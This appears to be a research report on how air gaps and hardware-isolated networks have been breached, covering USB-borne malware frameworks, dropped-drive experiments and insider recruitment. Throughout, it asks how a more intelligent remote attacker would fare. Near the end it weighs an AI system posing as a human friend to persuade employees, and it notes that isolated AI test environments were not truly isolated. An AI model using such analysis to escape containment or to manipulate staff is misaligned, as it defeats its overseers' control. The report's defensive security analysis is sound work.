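# Breaching air gaps and hardware-enforced network isolation

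## What an air gap is and what it has to stop

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer or network and the outside. Data can move on or off the isolated system only if someone carries it by hand, usually on a disc or USB stick. Armed forces, stock exchanges, insurers and biomedical manufacturers keep their most sensitive systems this way, according to *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* in the Hindustan Times. Air gaps are attractive because a remote attacker who knows of a flaw in the system's software still has no network connection through which to exploit it.

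Attackers have nonetheless crossed air gaps, and the known cases involve people and organisations of ordinary human ability. It is harder to say how much physical separation would protect against an attacker who is more intelligent but has no more physical access. Answering that requires defining the term carefully, because many networks that people call air-gapped are not.

### The terms

The usual definition of an air gap goes back to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for the engineers who write the internet's standards. AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian dictionary of security terms, gives a single wording for this glossary and a 2015 US government glossary. It defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where data crosses "only manually, under human control". Someone can therefore carry a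 USB stick into an air-gapped control room without abolishing the air gap, and data normally crosses an air gap this way.

This definition also covers two machines that communicate over Wi-Fi, since they have no physical connection either. In 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website certificates agree on security rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". One participant, Josefowitz (2022), argued in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* for a stricter requirement, that nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where no cable should be or a switch in an unexpected position. He worried that readers would take "no wireless" to mean wireless switched off in the settings. This worry is justified because malware may be able to switch a setting back on but cannot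 install a radio that the machine lacks. An inspector can also apply his test by looking at the equipment.

Some networks keep a link to the outside and rely on hardware to restrict it. A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, for instance because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. A unidirectional gateway is a data diode with software on each side that makes ordinary two-way protocols work across it. In this report, an "isolated network" is one that either has an air gap or connects to other networks only through hardware-enforced one-way links.

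A cross-domain guard checks, and sometimes rewrites, data before passing it between networks of different trust, such as a secret network and an unclassified one. It may pass data both ways, and its protection depends on how well its checks work. Removable media are USB drives, discs and other storage that people carry between computers. An industrial controller, or PLC (programmable logic controller), is a small computer that directly runs valves, motors and other plant equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, classes controllers as operational technology, which covers programmable systems that monitor or change something in the physical world, from factory lines to office ventilation.

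### Keeping secrets in and commands out

Isolation can serve two purposes, which restrict the flow of data in opposite directions. Confidentiality means that secrets do not leave the network. An intelligence service can let material such as news, maps and software updates into its secret network as long as nothing comes back out. Integrity means that harmful code and commands do not enter. The operator of a chemical works may let temperature readings leave the plant, since the head office wants them for planning, but must prevent outside commands from reaching a valve.

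The intelligence service therefore needs a one-way link that only lets data in, and the chemical works needs one that only lets data out. Each link serves one purpose and leaves the other unprotected. Malware that enters a secret network through an inward link cannot send files back along it, but it can still wipe the disks. An air gap with no link serves both purposes until someone needs to move a file.

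### The steps of an attack

An attack on an isolated network can require up to four things: getting code in, knowing the target, sending commands to the code once it is running, and getting data out or causing some effect.

Getting code in means getting a machine inside the air gap to run a program the attacker wrote or altered. The Center for Internet Security, in *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, told US state and local governments that no air-gap attack will work without an initial foothold. This is true of malware attacks, including the laboratory technique that prompted the warning, in which an infected computer leaks data by radio, but not of every theft. An employee can copy files to a disc and carry it out, and some equipment, even when it is not infected, gives off compromising emanations, which are unintended signals that reveal the data it handles.

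On an ordinary network, intruders need to know less about their target in advance because they can look around after breaking in. Malware behind an air gap can also look around, but it has no easy way to report what it finds. The attackers must therefore either know beforehand which machine matters and what it does, or write code that can work this out alone. Sending commands is also difficult. An intruder on a connected network can type an instruction, read the answer and try again within seconds, but across an air gap each new instruction has to wait for someone to bring in another USB stick, which may never happen.

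Theft and sabotage use these steps differently. A thief can know little about the target in advance, because the malware can collect every document it finds and leave the sorting to analysts. But the documents have to come out, so theft requires an outward path, and a large theft requires a high-capacity one. Sabotage can succeed without an outward path, because code built to damage one particular installation can carry all its instructions with it, as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, demonstrated. The saboteur must instead know enough about the target before the code goes in. Wiping every disk in reach takes little knowledge, but making a machine destroy itself while its operators notice nothing takes a great deal.

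A defence can therefore be excellent against one aim and nearly useless against the other. For example, a rule that no USB stick may leave the building makes stealing data much harder, but it doesn't stop a saboteur, who only needs to bring a stick in.

### A smarter attacker with the same access

"More intelligent" here means better at mental tasks that can be done remotely. Such an attacker finds software flaws that others miss, infers more about a target from small amounts of public information, writes code that handles unexpected conditions, plans further ahead, and is more persuasive. "No greater physical access" means that the attacker is no more able than earlier attackers to touch the equipment or send someone to do so.

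Physical access comes in two forms, and intelligence affects them very differently. With direct access, the attacker or the attacker's own agent reaches the machine. IBM's *Stopping cyberattacks at a major international airport*, a customer story for one of its security products, describes an air-gapped airport network that included information kiosks in public areas and had no control over traffic between its segments, so a person tampering with a kiosk might have reached essential services. With borrowed access, the attacker gets physical access through someone else, such as an employee, contractor or supplier, who may or may not know they are helping. At the same airport, USB drives were the only way to bring information in, and an employee could unknowingly carry malware on one.

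An attacker with "no greater physical access" might still borrow other people's access from far away, by persuading a technician, deceiving a supplier, or infecting a laptop that will later travel to the site. If the assumption rules this out, the air gap looks strong almost by definition, since data crosses only when someone carries it and the attacker cannot influence who does. It makes more sense to hold direct access fixed and treat borrowed access as something a more intelligent attacker might gain. However persuasive the attacker, borrowed access is still limited by how many people enter the room and how many drives they bring.

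The *Hindustan Times* quotes Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, as saying that India's defence networks are air-gapped, so people cannot mount a cyber attack on them, and that the threat now comes from insiders. His point about insiders is more persuasive than his claim that the air gap prevents cyber attacks, which assumes the networks are as separate as their owners believe.

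### Networks that were supposed to be separate

On 25 May 2011, Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, testified under oath to a congressional subcommittee about the department's hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). He said the department had never found the operations network, which runs the plant, separated from the enterprise network, which the office staff use. The two had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in some extreme cases.

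McGurk's testimony shows that separation between plant and office was rare, perhaps very rare, in the part of American industry that asked for help. The companies were not a random sample, because the assessments were voluntary and his teams also went out to firms that had already suffered an intrusion. He called the connections "direct", but he did not say that they were undocumented or that the owners had believed their plants to be isolated. A company with 250 links probably did not keep a full list of them, but that is a guess.

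Eric Byres, a controls engineer then at Belden, a maker of industrial networking equipment, drew a stronger conclusion in *The Air Gap* (Byres, 2013). He called the air gap a fairy tale and doubted that any true one existed among industrial control systems, except in trivial cases like his home thermostat, and perhaps in the controls of nuclear reactors. He pointed out that the makers' own engineering manuals contained no air gaps, and that Siemens had withdrawn its advice to use one from its security notices within months. His main argument is that engineers need to bring in new control logic from a consultant, operating system patches, virus signatures, and revised process recipes from the laboratory. If they disconnect the network, all of this arrives on USB drives and laptops instead, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect.

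The disagreement is partly about definition. Byres used "air gap" to mean the belief that a system can be truly isolated from the outside world, so in his sense a USB stick proves that the gap never existed. Under the glossary definition, the stick is the permitted way to move data across the gap. His point about USB drives is therefore a strong argument about how much protection an air gap gives, but it does not show that air gaps are rare. He relied chiefly on McGurk's testimony for that claim, so Byres and McGurk count as one body of evidence on it.

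Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) had already replied to an earlier version of his argument. It maintained that traditional air gaps survived in the most sensitive control systems, while one-way hardware isolated networks elsewhere. Its writer had just joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells unidirectional gateways, so both sides had a stake in the question. They hardly differ on whether real air gaps exist, since both accept that there may be some where the danger is greatest, and neither counted them.

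People still use the term loosely, as a more recent case shows. In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described Operation Highland, an intrusion with traces going back to 2016 by a group that it calls Velvet Ant and links to China. The target was a critical infrastructure network in a large organisation. Toulas (2026), in *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade*, put "air-gapped" in quotation marks, while the Czech site Volný used the word without them. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, referred more exactly to isolation from direct internet connectivity in *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026).

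The attackers reached the segregated network indirectly, by first taking over servers that faced the internet. They changed the settings of one web server so that it passed specially formed requests from outside to a second server deeper in the organisation. A small program on that second server opened remote login sessions on machines inside the segregated network and ran scripts on them. The group then replaced the login software on many machines with altered copies that recorded administrators' passwords and commands (The Hacker News, 2026). It could get code in, study the target, issue commands and obtain data, all over existing connections.

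The Highland network had no air gap by either the glossary definition or Josefowitz's test, because it was a segment of a larger network and could be reached through it by an indirect route. Finding that route took skill and patience, but nobody had to carry anything across or move a cable. The missing internet link did hinder the defenders. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, most machines in the segment could not download clean replacements for the altered software, and Sygnia had to build a laboratory to rehearse the repair. Several of the test environments for AI systems that their operators called isolated in 2026 also fail the glossary definition, because they kept filtered connections to the outside.

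South Korea's military intranet is the harder case because it really had been separate. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the armed forces had called the network safe because it was separate from the internet. When news broke that year of an attack on a server at the country's cyber command, the lawmaker Kim Jin-pyo guessed that no secrets had left the intranet because it had no direct connection to that server, according to Security Affairs in *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*.

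By December the defence ministry had a different account. It said the attackers, whom it suspected to be North Korean, had entered the intranet through a server at the forces' main information centre, and the malware had reached 3,200 computers, 700 of them linked to the intranet, according to a news agency report in the Arab Times. Softpedia quotes the ministry as blaming "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation". Business Insider reports that the attackers first broke into a South Korean security firm whose software the military used, then got through via a single computer plugged into both networks. A lawmaker named Rhee complained that someone should have removed the connector jack immediately after maintenance.

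The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* reports that in October 2017 officials confirmed the theft of more than 200 gigabytes of data, including plans for a war with North Korea. The volume suggests that the data was taken through a network connection, because leaking 200 gigabytes would take more than a century at 60 bytes a second, the speed the *Hindustan Times* gives for one laboratory method of leaking data by radio.

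If Rhee's account is right, the intranet had an air gap until the maintenance work and lost it when the jack was left plugged in. An inspection could have found the cable, which is the evidence Josefowitz had in mind: a connection that should not be there. This is also an unusual form of borrowed access, because someone authorized to be in the room made the physical connection that the attackers could not make, and none of the reports suggests that the attackers had to ask for it.

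## Infections carried on removable drives

In South Korea, the attackers reached an isolated intranet because someone had left a cable in place. In most known breaches of air gaps, however, the malware crossed on a USB drive that someone carried over during ordinary work.

### Agent.BTZ

In 2008 Agent.BTZ, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next), got into the classified networks of the US military. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, declassified the episode two years later to raise concern in Congress about military information security, according to iTnews' *Flash drive exposed US war plans*. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010) called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. He wrote that it began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm copied itself onto a network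 belonging to US Central Command, which was running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems.

Lynn said in remarks published by the Council on Foreign Relations that until then the Pentagon had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks. He added that the thumb drive had been transferring data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones. The glossary definition of an air gap allows such transfers.

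*AgentBTZ*, from the newsletter FirstFactCheck, explains that the worm copied itself to every drive plugged into an infected machine and added an autorun file. This file used a convenience in Windows to start the worm as soon as the drive was plugged into another computer, without the user clicking on anything. According to MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, the worm also left a file called thumb.dd on each drive, containing details of the infected system and logs of activity. If someone later plugged the drive into a computer with internet access, that file had left the classified network.

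Agent.BTZ also tried to download a further program, as it would on any connected computer, and this kind of behaviour probably led to its discovery. On 24 October 2008 engineers noticed a beacon, a signal that malware sends to its operators, apparently coming from inside Central Command's classified computers. This detail comes from Fred Kaplan's 2016 book *Dark Territory*, as retold in Quartz's *A 2008 Russian hack on the US was way crazier*. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", not that any was. The iTnews headline about exposed war plans goes further.

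The Pentagon named its response Operation Buckshot Yankee, and Lynn said it took a lot of time, energy and money. The Defense Department banned CDs, USB drives and other removable media, and partly lifted the ban in 2010. U.S. Air Forces Central said that if someone plugged in a banned device, even to charge its battery, the computer went offline until it was declared safe. The user's account stayed locked until the user had repeated the security training and the squadron commander had approved restoring the account. Redmond Channel Partner's *Malware Targets US Military Computers* (2008) pointed out that the ban was hard on troops in the field, who often carried critical data on flash drives because wireless links were unreliable.

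It is still unclear who sent the worm, or whether anyone aimed it at the military. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming a country. According to Quartz's account of Kaplan's book, Russian intelligence agents noticed that American service members bought computer supplies at kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul, so they supplied the kiosks with cheap thumb drives loaded with malware and waited for someone to plug one into a secure computer. Richard George, a National Security Agency cryptographer who worked on the response, thought the infection probably started in an internet café, according to FirstFactCheck.

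*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that some of the troops who had worked to contain the worm doubted that it was an attack and found Lynn's claim hard to back up. It described the worm as a variant of a relatively benign one that was already three years old. According to SecurityWeek, outside commentators were sceptical too. The worm's age does not settle the matter, because an intelligence service might well adapt a common worm so that its attack would look like an ordinary nuisance. Many analysts attribute Agent.BTZ to Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, but others are not convinced. The kiosk story is the most specific account and the hardest to check. It fits awkwardly with Lynn's account because Kabul is not in the Middle East, although someone could have carried a drive bought in Kabul to the region.

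These accounts imply different amounts of physical access. Stocking kiosks requires agents in Kabul, but not on a military base. An attacker can infect the computers in an internet café from another continent, and a worm that arrived by chance would have needed no agents either. In each case, troops carried the worm between networks on their drives. An adapted version of an old worm was enough to exploit this, so the free movement of drives seems to have mattered more than the attacker's skill.

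### Seventeen frameworks compared

Agent.BTZ is one of 17 sets of malware for crossing air gaps that the Slovak security company ESET had counted by 2020. Four of them came to light in the first half of that year. ESET (2021) compared the 17 using published work from more than ten organisations and some analysis of its own. It calls them frameworks because they usually consist of several components that work together.

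ESET's researchers debated what to count and settled on malware that creates a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, whether the channel runs both ways or only outward. This excludes code that enters a network, does its damage and never communicates again. One of their main findings is that all 17 frameworks were built for espionage, with sabotage as an extra in at least one. But a definition that requires a channel back to the attacker will mostly pick out spying tools, so the count is weak evidence of how often saboteurs cross air gaps.

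Most of the 17 are what ESET calls connected frameworks. The attackers first infect a computer with internet access, typically through an email attachment, a link or a USB worm. When someone inserts a drive, malware on that computer adds malicious code to it, and an unwitting employee carries the drive to the isolated side. The attackers can run the whole operation from abroad. The rarer offline frameworks don't use an internet-connected computer. Everything about them indicates that an operator or collaborator on site prepares the drive, starts the malware on the isolated machine and retrieves the stolen files.

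The frameworks also differ in whether the attackers can send the malware commands once it is inside. In about half of them, information flows only outward, so the attackers can't update or redirect the malware. It arrives with a fixed task, usually to survey the machine and copy certain files. Two-way frameworks let the attackers send commands in on the drive, but most support only a few commands, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a particular program from the drive.

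To get the malicious code to run on the isolated machine, attackers have used three methods:

- **Automatic execution.** The code runs without any action by the user beyond connecting or viewing the drive, usually because of a flaw in Windows. The best-known example is the shortcut-file flaw that Stuxnet exploited.
- **A deceived user.** Someone opens a document or software installer on the drive without knowing that the attackers have altered it.
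- **A complicit user.** The code lies hidden on the drive until a person with access to the machine deliberately starts it.

Greater intelligence would help an attacker most with the first two methods, which depend on flaws in Windows and convincing decoys. Starting hidden code by hand requires a willing person in the room, so intelligence would help there only with recruiting one.

All 17 frameworks attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than 75% used malicious shortcut or autorun files, either to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from there. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical shortcut-file flaws in the preceding decade, so attackers had new flaws to exploit as Microsoft fixed old ones.

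ESET found no framework that used a covert physical channel such as sound, light or radio. It knew of alleged sightings, but of no peer-reviewed analysis of one. It therefore advised defenders to deal with USB drives before worrying about these laboratory techniques.

The agreement is somewhat informative because the frameworks did not all come from the same people. The Hacker News (2021) lists eight attributions involving seven groups, including DarkHotel, APT28, the Equation Group and Mustang Panda. These groups had different sponsors and presumably different budgets, but all chose the USB drive. That may be because nothing else works as well, or because the drive worked well enough that they had no reason to try anything harder. ESET's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for how a more intelligent attacker would fare against a site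 that has banned drives.

### One round trip

In 2024, ESET gave the best public description of how a connected framework works. It covers the tools that GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, had used against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019.

The group first infects a computer with internet access, by a route ESET could not establish. When someone inserts a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. One of the group's later tools hid the most recently modified folder on the drive and took over its name and icon, and ESET believes this malware does the same. The malware starts when someone carries the drive to an isolated computer and opens what looks like the folder.

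The component that moves programs between the two sides, which ESET named GoldenDealer, checks whether the machine can reach the internet. If the machine cannot, GoldenDealer records its operating system, user accounts, and installed and running programs, and hides this description on the drive. When the drive goes back into the connected computer, GoldenDealer sends the description to the attackers' server. The server replies with one or more programs and a list of the machines that should run them.

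When the drive is next plugged into the isolated computer, the programs run without anyone opening a file, because GoldenDealer is already active there. Files the attackers want are copied to the drive, and a different tool uploads them once the drive is back in the connected computer. GoldenDealer also marks the drives it detects, so it loads programs only onto those that have been in both kinds of computer.

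The drive therefore has to go to the isolated computer at least twice before the attackers receive anything they chose after seeing what was there. If one drive makes the trip once a week, they can exchange about 50 messages a year with their malware, a number that an intruder on a connected network might exceed in an hour. A more intelligent attacker could get more out of each trip, for example by sending code that selects valuable files without further instructions.

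### Finds since the comparison

After the embassy attack, GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a national government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024, using a new and more modular set of tools. Some infected machines collected files, while others passed on commands and settings or sent material out. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two separate toolsets for breaching air gaps within five years. ESET has not tied GoldenJackal to any state. The name of a communication protocol in the code suggests Russian-speaking developers, but ESET treats this as weak evidence.

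The security company Zscaler found another connected framework in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign named Ruby Jumper and attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group that works for North Korea. The victim opens a malicious shortcut file, which installs the malware while displaying an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict. The attackers control the first stage through an ordinary cloud storage service. The malware includes its own copy of the Ruby programming language, disguised as a utility for USB drives.

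Two of the Ruby Jumper tools work together to cross the air gap. VIRUSTASK spreads the infection by hiding the files on a USB drive and replacing them with shortcuts of the same names. When a user plugs the drive into another computer and clicks on a shortcut, the malware starts there. THUMBSBD then uses a hidden folder, named to look like the Windows recycle bin, to carry commands in and stolen data out. It runs a command only if the command's identifier matches the machine.

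Ruby Jumper fully fits ESET's 2021 description because it attacks Windows, uses USB drives and depends on shortcut files and a deceived user. It is weaker evidence of an actual breach than GoldenJackal's embassy operation, because Park explains what the tools can do but names no isolated network that they entered. One file that VIRUSTASK needs to infect a new machine was empty when the malware installed it, and Park thinks the operators fill it in later, by hand or by command. The surveillance program that records keystrokes, sound and video communicates with its server over a live connection, so it suits connected victims better than isolated ones.

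In a case from Japan, the infections are confirmed but the attacker is unclear. In June 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported, based on leaked internal documents, that the Ground Self-Defense Force had used counterfeit USB drives containing malware for nearly a year. According to CyberInsider, the malware infected more than 50 computers, some of them in classified command systems. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the drives arrived in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake. Staff at a regional headquarters near Osaka discovered the malware in February 2025 because a computer was running slowly.

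24 Канал's *Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, a Ukrainian report on the same investigation, gives more detail. The force checked nearly 480 computers, so more than one in ten were infected. Almost half of the infected computers belonged to isolated systems that held secret data. The malware ran as soon as a drive was plugged in. An unnamed official admitted that many controls had failed and that nobody knew why the antivirus check had missed the drives.

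The force maintained that no secrets had leaked, because the malware could not send anything to hackers over the internet. But GoldenJackal's malware copied files onto a drive that later reached a connected computer, so the force's reasoning holds only if this malware could not do the same. There may also have been nobody waiting for the files. American specialists linked the malware to Chinese hackers, but other experts suggested that careless factories had infected the drives by accident. The drives were cheap fakes with microSD cards inside, which supposedly held a terabyte but actually held less than a quarter of that. Nikkei also read some 8,400 Amazon reviews of popular USB drives and found 25 complaints, nearly all from the American site, about new drives that arrived already infected. A buyer's antivirus warning can be a false alarm, so these complaints only make accidental infection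 plausible.

As in 2008, malware may have reached secret computers without anyone targeting them. The official response has also begun similarly, with a closer look at the drives. After the force acknowledged the infections, Nakanishi (2026) reported in *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* that Japan's government is preparing a nationwide survey of how municipalities use USB memory.

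USB worms are also still used against government offices more generally. GetUSB.info's *The Return of the USB Worm* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a spying operation that used a USB worm against a Southeast Asian government organisation between June and August 2025. Such a worm crosses an air gap only if someone takes an infected drive to an isolated machine, but whoever releases it does not need to know where the drives will go.

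### Machines that send no reports

Security companies discover much of the malware they describe from telemetry, the reports their products send from customers' computers. Isolated computers send no telemetry, which ESET calls a significant blind spot that delays discovery. Several of the 17 frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.

Much of an attack can remain hidden even when researchers study it closely, as they did with GoldenJackal. ESET never saw the component that infected the USB drives at the embassy, or the one that copied files from the isolated computer onto them. It inferred that both existed because the rest of the system would not work without them. ESET discovered the 2019 attack only by working backwards from different tools it found in 2022, and the public first heard of the attack in 2024.

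The blind spot is larger for offline frameworks than for connected ones. Security products can find the components that a connected framework has on ordinary computers, but an offline framework has none there, so offline frameworks may seem rare partly because they are hard to find. Every known framework attacked Windows, but this may also partly reflect detection, since security companies see most where they have the most customers. Malware on isolated machines also tends to be found because it does something noticeable, as when Agent.BTZ sent out a beacon and the Japanese infection slowed a computer down, so quieter malware might still be running on such machines.

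The Vault 7 leak, a set of documents about the CIA's hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017, provides a partial check on this bias. Three of ESET's 17 frameworks came from the leak. ESET had no samples of them, so their inclusion did not depend on a security product catching them. They too used USB drives against Windows machines, which suggests that at least one very well-funded agency was still using drives between 2013 and 2016, when the tools were in operation. But three tools from a single agency are a small sample, and an agency may keep its most unusual methods in files that nobody leaked.

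The absence of covert physical channels from the 17 frameworks on ESET's list is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one in ten of all such frameworks used a covert physical channel, a random sample of 17 would still include none of them about one time in six. ESET's list is not a random sample, and it is most likely to be missing the attackers skilled enough to avoid notice.

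## The people who carry drives and data across

Every USB attack on an isolated network needs someone to take the drive to the machine. An unwitting carrier, like the troops who spread Agent.BTZ, does this as part of ordinary work without knowing that the drive contains malware. A rule-breaker knows that the rules forbid it but means no harm, like a technician who uses a personal stick because the approved one is locked in a colleague's desk. A deliberate insider intends to steal from the network or damage it. Better information may change an unwitting carrier's behavior, and more convenient procedures may help with a rule-breaker, but a deliberate insider already knows the procedures and can plan around them.

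People who break the rules can also open a path without a drive, by connecting an unauthorised device. The Hindustan Times reports that someone connected a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, to the network of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory without authorisation. In April 2018 a hacker got in through it, stayed hidden for about 10 months and took about 500 megabytes of data. The laboratory's network had no air gap, but a similar device with a radio could connect an isolated network to the outside without the owners' knowledge.

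### Dropped drives

Security testers have long claimed that they can break into an organisation by leaving USB sticks where its staff will find them. In *Social Engineering, the USB Way*, Stasiukonis (2006) described doing this at a credit union whose employees knew that a security test was coming. He scattered 20 drives around the car park and smoking areas. Employees found 15 and plugged all of them into company computers, where a program on the drives collected passwords and emailed them to his firm.

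*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, published by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues in 2016, describes a more careful test from the year before. Students dropped 297 drives at 30 places on the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign campus, including car parks, hallways and classrooms. Some drives had no label. Others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files looked like documents and photos but were web pages that fetched an image from the researchers' server when someone opened them on a computer with internet access. No code ran on the finders' machines.

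The researchers put the success rate between 45% and 98%. The lower figure counts the 135 drives on which someone opened at least one file. The upper figure counts all 290 drives that people took from where the students had left them, as if every one had been plugged in. That figure is too high, because finders returned 54 drives and the researchers say 36 of these had never been in a computer. Leaving out those 36 lowers it to about 86%. One of the researchers gave a rate of 48% in *Concerns about usb security are real* (Bursztein, 2016), which press accounts often repeat, but the study's own count comes to 45%.

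The first finder opened a file within six minutes of the drop, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. Finders opened 45% of the plain drives, 50% of those marked confidential and 53% of those with keys. No label raised the rate by a statistically significant amount, so more elaborate bait would have gained an attacker little here. A return address may have lowered the rate to 29%, perhaps because finders could contact the owner without opening anything, but with only about 60 drives of each type, this difference could be chance.

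Of the 62 finders who gave valid answers to a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive and 18% said they were curious. Their behaviour was more mixed. On the drives with personal files, 14 of the finders whose first choice the researchers recorded opened the owner's résumé first, and 13 opened the holiday photos. Most finders took no precautions, but five used a computer they were willing to lose. One of them wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer," which put the university's equipment at risk instead of the finder's own.

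These results are hard to apply to a secured site. Most of the survey respondents were students, and they faced no rule like the Pentagon's ban on removable media. The experiment could not have detected a drive crossing an air gap, because a file opened on an isolated computer could not have fetched the image. It measured how readily people put an unknown drive into a connected computer, which is only the first stage of most known attacks. Someone also had to walk around the campus dropping drives, which a remote attacker could not do without hiring help.

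Other tests have produced very different rates, partly because they counted different things. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security dropped discs and drives outside the buildings of government agencies and contractors. Of the people who picked one up, 60% plugged it into an office computer, and 90% did so when the item had an official logo, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Dissent (2011), *Human Errors Fuel Hacking as Test Shows Nothing Prevents Idiocy*. These percentages exclude items that nobody picked up. The effect of the logo suggests that bait may matter more in an office than it did on the campus. When the trade association CompTIA left 200 drives in busy public places in four American cities, finders plugged in about one in five, according to Help Net Security's *Social experiment*.

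In Luxembourg in 2025, the security association Clusil left 240 drives in public places and finders opened 16% of them, according to Paperjam. One finder waited 133 days before opening one. Another, a security analyst whose job was to watch for intrusions, sent his manager a photo of the drive, then opened it before he knew what he was supposed to do with it.

*Is this your USB?* (2025) comes closest to a replication at the kind of organisation that might have an isolated network. The study dropped 235 drives at a large university, two government agencies and a non-governmental organisation, and people activated 20 of them (8.51%). This total combines campus and office results, so it is not a rate for government staff, but it suggests that the Illinois figure is too high for many workplaces.

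### Why a low rate is not enough

If each drive has a probability p of being opened, independently of the others, the chance that someone opens at least one of n drives is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the Illinois rate of 45%, five drives give a chance of about 95%. If training cut the rate to 2%, a hundred drives would still give about 87%.

If an attacker leaves a hundred drives for people to find, training would have to cut the rate at which people plug them in to about one in 2,000 to keep the chance of at least one being plugged in below 5%. That seems unachievable. In a survey of 300 IT professionals at a 2013 security conference, 78% admitted to having plugged in a drive they had found, according to IT Business Edge's *Thumb Drive Security Failures as Widespread as Ever*.

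The same calculation applies to drives that staff bring in for legitimate work. A site that receives two drives a week receives about a hundred a year. If each has a 2% chance of carrying malware that runs, the site has an 87% chance of at least one infection within the year.

The independence assumption is only roughly true, because finders talk to each other. One organisation in Luxembourg found several identical sticks on its premises and, in less than 45 minutes, called an emergency meeting, isolated the sticks and locked them in a safe. So a hundred drives in one car park might raise an alarm that five would not. However, the researchers in Illinois judged their attack largely successful even though students were discussing the drives online by the second day and some were warning others not to plug them in.

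Rates also differ between sites. If half of all sites have a rate of 4% and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred drives dropped at a randomly chosen site succeeds is only 49%. Technical blocks are valuable because they can reduce a site's rate to zero. Training has to work on each person separately, whereas a computer that cannot read USB drives rejects them no matter who plugs them in.

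Schneier (2012), in *Dropped USB Sticks in Parking Lot as Actual Attack Vector*, similarly argued that the problem is less that people plug in the sticks than that computers run software from them. Windows no longer runs programs automatically from USB drives, which defeats many older attacks. But a flaw in a technical safeguard exposes every machine that relies on it, and a more intelligent attacker would be better at finding such flaws.

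### Deliberate insiders

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from a classified network that the government kept separate from the internet, and later passed them to WikiLeaks. In an online chat she described bringing in rewritable CDs labelled as pop music, erasing the music and writing files in its place. Manning already had a security clearance and a computer that could write discs, so she didn't need malware or a software flaw. Little more than a year earlier the Pentagon had banned removable media because of Agent.BTZ, but it had evidently not disabled every disc writer.

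Manning acted on her own initiative, but the Indian Air Force chief's warning of 16 November 2026 concerned insiders recruited by a foreign service. Air Chief Marshal Dixit said honey traps, in which a recruiter feigns romantic interest, were only one aspect of the problem and also mentioned multi-level marketing and loan sharks, according to NDTV's *What Shields India's Military Against Honey Traps?*. Delhi Police had recently arrested an officer. Investigators say a woman suspected of working for a Pakistani handler had befriended him on social media during a difficult time in his personal life.

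The Indian Express' *‘Not a honey trap, it’s cyber espionage’* (2026) reports that police allege the officer leaked war-plan documents, details of drone capabilities and the locations of military units. They also accuse him of trying to install data-stealing malware on a colleague's phone. A unit's location is short enough to memorise, so no control on drives would stop an officer from passing it on.

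If the allegations are true, the handler gained use of the officer's access through an approach that began on social media. A more persuasive remote attacker might do this more often.

### What a more persuasive attacker gains

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can out-argue skilled people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

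In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage in the policy debates seems to have come from volume. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI systems only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI system posing as a human friend would need to stay within much the same limits to avoid being recognized as an AI. It would still argue about as well as an elite debater, and it could approach many employees at once.

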